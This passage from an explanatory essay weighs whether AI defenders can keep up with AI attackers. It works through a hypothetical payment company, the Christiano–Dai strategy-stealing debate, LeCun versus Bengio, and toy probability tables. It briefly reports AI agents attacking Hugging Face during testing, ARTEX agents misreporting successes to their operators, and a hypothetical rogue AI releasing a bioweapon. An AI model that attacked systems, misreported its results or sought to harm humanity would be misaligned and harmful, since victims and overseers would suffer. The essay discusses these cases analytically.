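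Ransomware, which keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays, works in a similar way. Suppose an attacker threatens to leave the payment company's files encrypted forever, which would cost the company $2 million and the attacker nothing. In that one case, the company would lose less by paying any ransom below $2 million, but paying would encourage the next attacker. The company can't make an equivalent threat, because the attacker has no payment system to lose.

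The company can respond by reducing how much it could lose. If it can restore everything from an offline backup for $100,000, it has little reason to pay the attacker more than that. But a backup doesn't help if the attacker threatens to publish customers' records, and the company can only prepare for that by storing fewer records or making stolen ones unreadable.

Christiano worries less about recklessness, because he thinks an agent trying to kill everyone is more likely to succeed than one that takes careless risks. Wei Dai replied that some people do want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AI to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want an empty universe have an advantage. Recklessness is a more common problem on ordinary networks. An attacker can run untested code on a stranger's server and move on if it crashes, while the company has to test its repairs.

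### Manipulating the person in charge

An aligned AI takes its aims from a person, so an enemy can redirect it by changing what that person wants. Christiano notes that people could protect themselves by speaking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but many would find this too great a sacrifice.

For the payment company, the manipulation could be as simple as a phone call. Suppose its agent has isolated a server, and someone imitating the backup supplier's engineer persuades the night supervisor that the isolation is destroying data. The supervisor tells the agent to reconnect the server. The agent confirms the supervisor's identity and authority, then obeys, which lets the intruder back in even though every part of the system worked as designed. Making the agent more obedient would not prevent this. Requiring a second person to call the supplier on a known number would help, but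 it would also delay honest requests.

Attackers have a version of this problem too. Decoys like those in Mantis can mislead attackers' agents, and ARTEX agents claimed successes that their operators may not have been able to trust. But an attacker who loses one agent to a decoy can usually start another, whereas one bad order from the night supervisor may expose the company.

### Whether people can keep control and still keep up

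Wei Dai's main objection in the comments was that people may have to give up control to follow a clever strategy. Suppose someone playing chess against a superhuman program can see that the program's position keeps improving but doesn't know how to respond. Their only good option is to let a chess program of their own choose every move and play purely to win. Dai sees a basic tension between an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes, including their mistakes, and one that can compete over the long term.

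Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as making money while leaving the user in control of it. If the user would expect a rival's resources to be more useful than those their own AI was gathering, an AI that understood this would gather the kind the rival had. It could get into a good position first and ask the user later how to use it.

This answer to Dai works best when the user can postpone the important decisions. A security agent can isolate a laptop and ask questions afterwards, but it can't safely do the same with a hospital's medication server.

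Dai also objected to the word "assumption", because in practice people were treating it as a goal, something to make true through research. Christiano agreed that the goal needed a better name. Likewise, a company that buys a defensive agent can't assume it is as good as the attacker's.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought humans would probably keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting each other. He was less sure how the world would reach that position, because he usually worried about scenarios where people deploy AI without having solved alignment. He conceded that people might mostly solve it and still face a few unaligned systems, built by accident or on purpose. The contest between security agents and ARTEX partly resembles that situation, although ARTEX's agents pursue the goals of criminals and spies rather than their own.

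### LeCun and Bengio on good AI and bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more confident case for defence by AI. Before a public debate in June 2023, he told The Hub that people had always found countermeasures to the misuse of technology. He said that good people outnumber bad ones and are better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. His example was social media, where companies already relied heavily on AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

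In a January 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun also said that developers should share AI as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He said smarter, good AIs would take down a badly behaved one, as police and armies deal with violent people. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could download powerful AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI was.

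LeCun argues that good people will have more and better AI, and that the side with more and better AI will win. The second claim is close to the strategy-stealing assumption. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, disputes that claim.

Bengio replied in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that a majority of good AIs might not defeat a rogue minority, because the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is easier. The attacker can choose the method that defenders are least able to stop. Bengio's main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker could develop in secret and release all at once, leaving defenders to look for a cure while people died. Human attackers have reason to fear that a disease will spread back to them, but an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would have no such reason.

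Bengio also doubts that an owner's good intentions guarantee a good AI. The attack on Hugging Face supports this point, because the agents came from OpenAI, which was testing them and did not intend to steal from anyone. The number of AIs with well-meaning owners is therefore a poor measure of how many AIs are safe.

Bengio and LeCun partly agree. In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio accepts that AI could help defend against hostile AI, including in cybersecurity, and that a large and diverse set of safe systems would be useful. But he warns that the safe systems have to exist first, and that defence by AI is no "silver bullet". He is most concerned about a sudden technical advance that makes one system far more capable than all the others, since the good AIs might then outnumber it but have no effective response. LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for engineers to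 make each generation safe.

Recent incidents don't settle whether wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's team could analyse the July attack because it could download a capable model and run it without a provider's filter. ARTEX's users benefited similarly from models with few visible guardrails.

The kind of harm also matters. LeCun's optimism is reasonable when the defender gets another chance. A moderation system that misses a violent post can remove it an hour later, and a company can restore a wiped server from a good backup. Bengio's warning applies better to stolen medical records and to attacks that could kill people before anyone responds.

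### Fifty ways into one company

Even a very good defender can lose when the attacker needs only one success. Suppose the payment company has 50 entry points, such as login pages, supplier accounts and staff laptops, and its agent misses an attack on any one of them with a probability of 1%. As with repeated prompt injections, if the misses are independent, an attacker who tries all 50 gets in somewhere with a probability of

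1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Real misses are rarely independent. If they all come from one blind spot, such as a file format the agent can't read, then either all 50 entry points are protected or none are, and the attacker's chance of getting in is only 1%. A single agent with one blind spot fails less often than 50 agents with unrelated weaknesses, but each failure is much worse because it exposes every entry point at once. If a supplier sells the same agent to 1,000 companies, an attacker who finds the blind spot can enter all of them.

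After getting in, an intruder still has to avoid discovery for long enough to reach their target. Suppose they need ten hours inside the network to reach the card data, and in each hour the company has a 20% chance of finding them, removing them and repairing the way in. Their chance of avoiding discovery for all ten hours is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An intruder who needs only two hours has a 64% chance.

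| Situation | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent misses, and getting in is enough | 39% |
| Half of each 1% comes from a shared blind spot | 23% |
| All misses come from one shared blind spot | 1% |
| Independent misses, and the intruder needs ten hours inside | 5% |
| Independent misses, and the intruder needs two hours inside | 27% |

The last two rows assume that the company's chance of finding an intruder doesn't depend on why its agent missed the break-in. But if the same agent guards the entry points and searches the network, whatever fooled it at the login page may fool it again inside, and the attacker's chance goes back towards 39%. The company should therefore use different methods for the two jobs, even if it uses the same agent at every entry point.

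The table also shows that going from ten hours to two raises the attacker's chance of success from 5% to 27%, even if the attacker gets no better at breaking in. The company could respond by detecting intruders faster or by making the card data harder to reach, for example by keeping it on a separate network.

### When both sides invest more

Both sides can buy better AI, so it matters which benefits more from extra investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) using contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of winning. Their simple models cover ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest this pattern may help explain the effects of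 AI that mainly scales up what people can already do.

A toy example shows how such a reversal can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. The attacker then has a particular flaw available with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and has at least one of the ten with probability

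1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

When neither side searches much, the attacker rarely finds anything. As both search harder, the attacker finds more flaws that the defender has missed. When both search harder still, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few for the attacker to find. Two equally capable sides can therefore produce a very dangerous period or a very safe one, depending on how thoroughly both search.

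If both sides used the same AI model, they might tend to find the same flaws, which would help a defender who searched first. This is the closest network defence comes to stealing the attacker's strategy. But new code brings new flaws, and attackers can use stolen passwords or deceive employees, so they may always have a way in.

The example also assumes that every patch works. If one patch in ten fails, the attacker still has a 65% chance of a usable flaw even when both sides find all ten flaws. When both find 99% of them, the chance is 68%. Cutting the patch failure rate from 10% to 1% would then reduce that chance to 18%, while finding the last 1% of flaws would reduce it only to 65%. Past a certain point, the payment company would gain more from checking its agent's patches than from buying an agent that finds more flaws.
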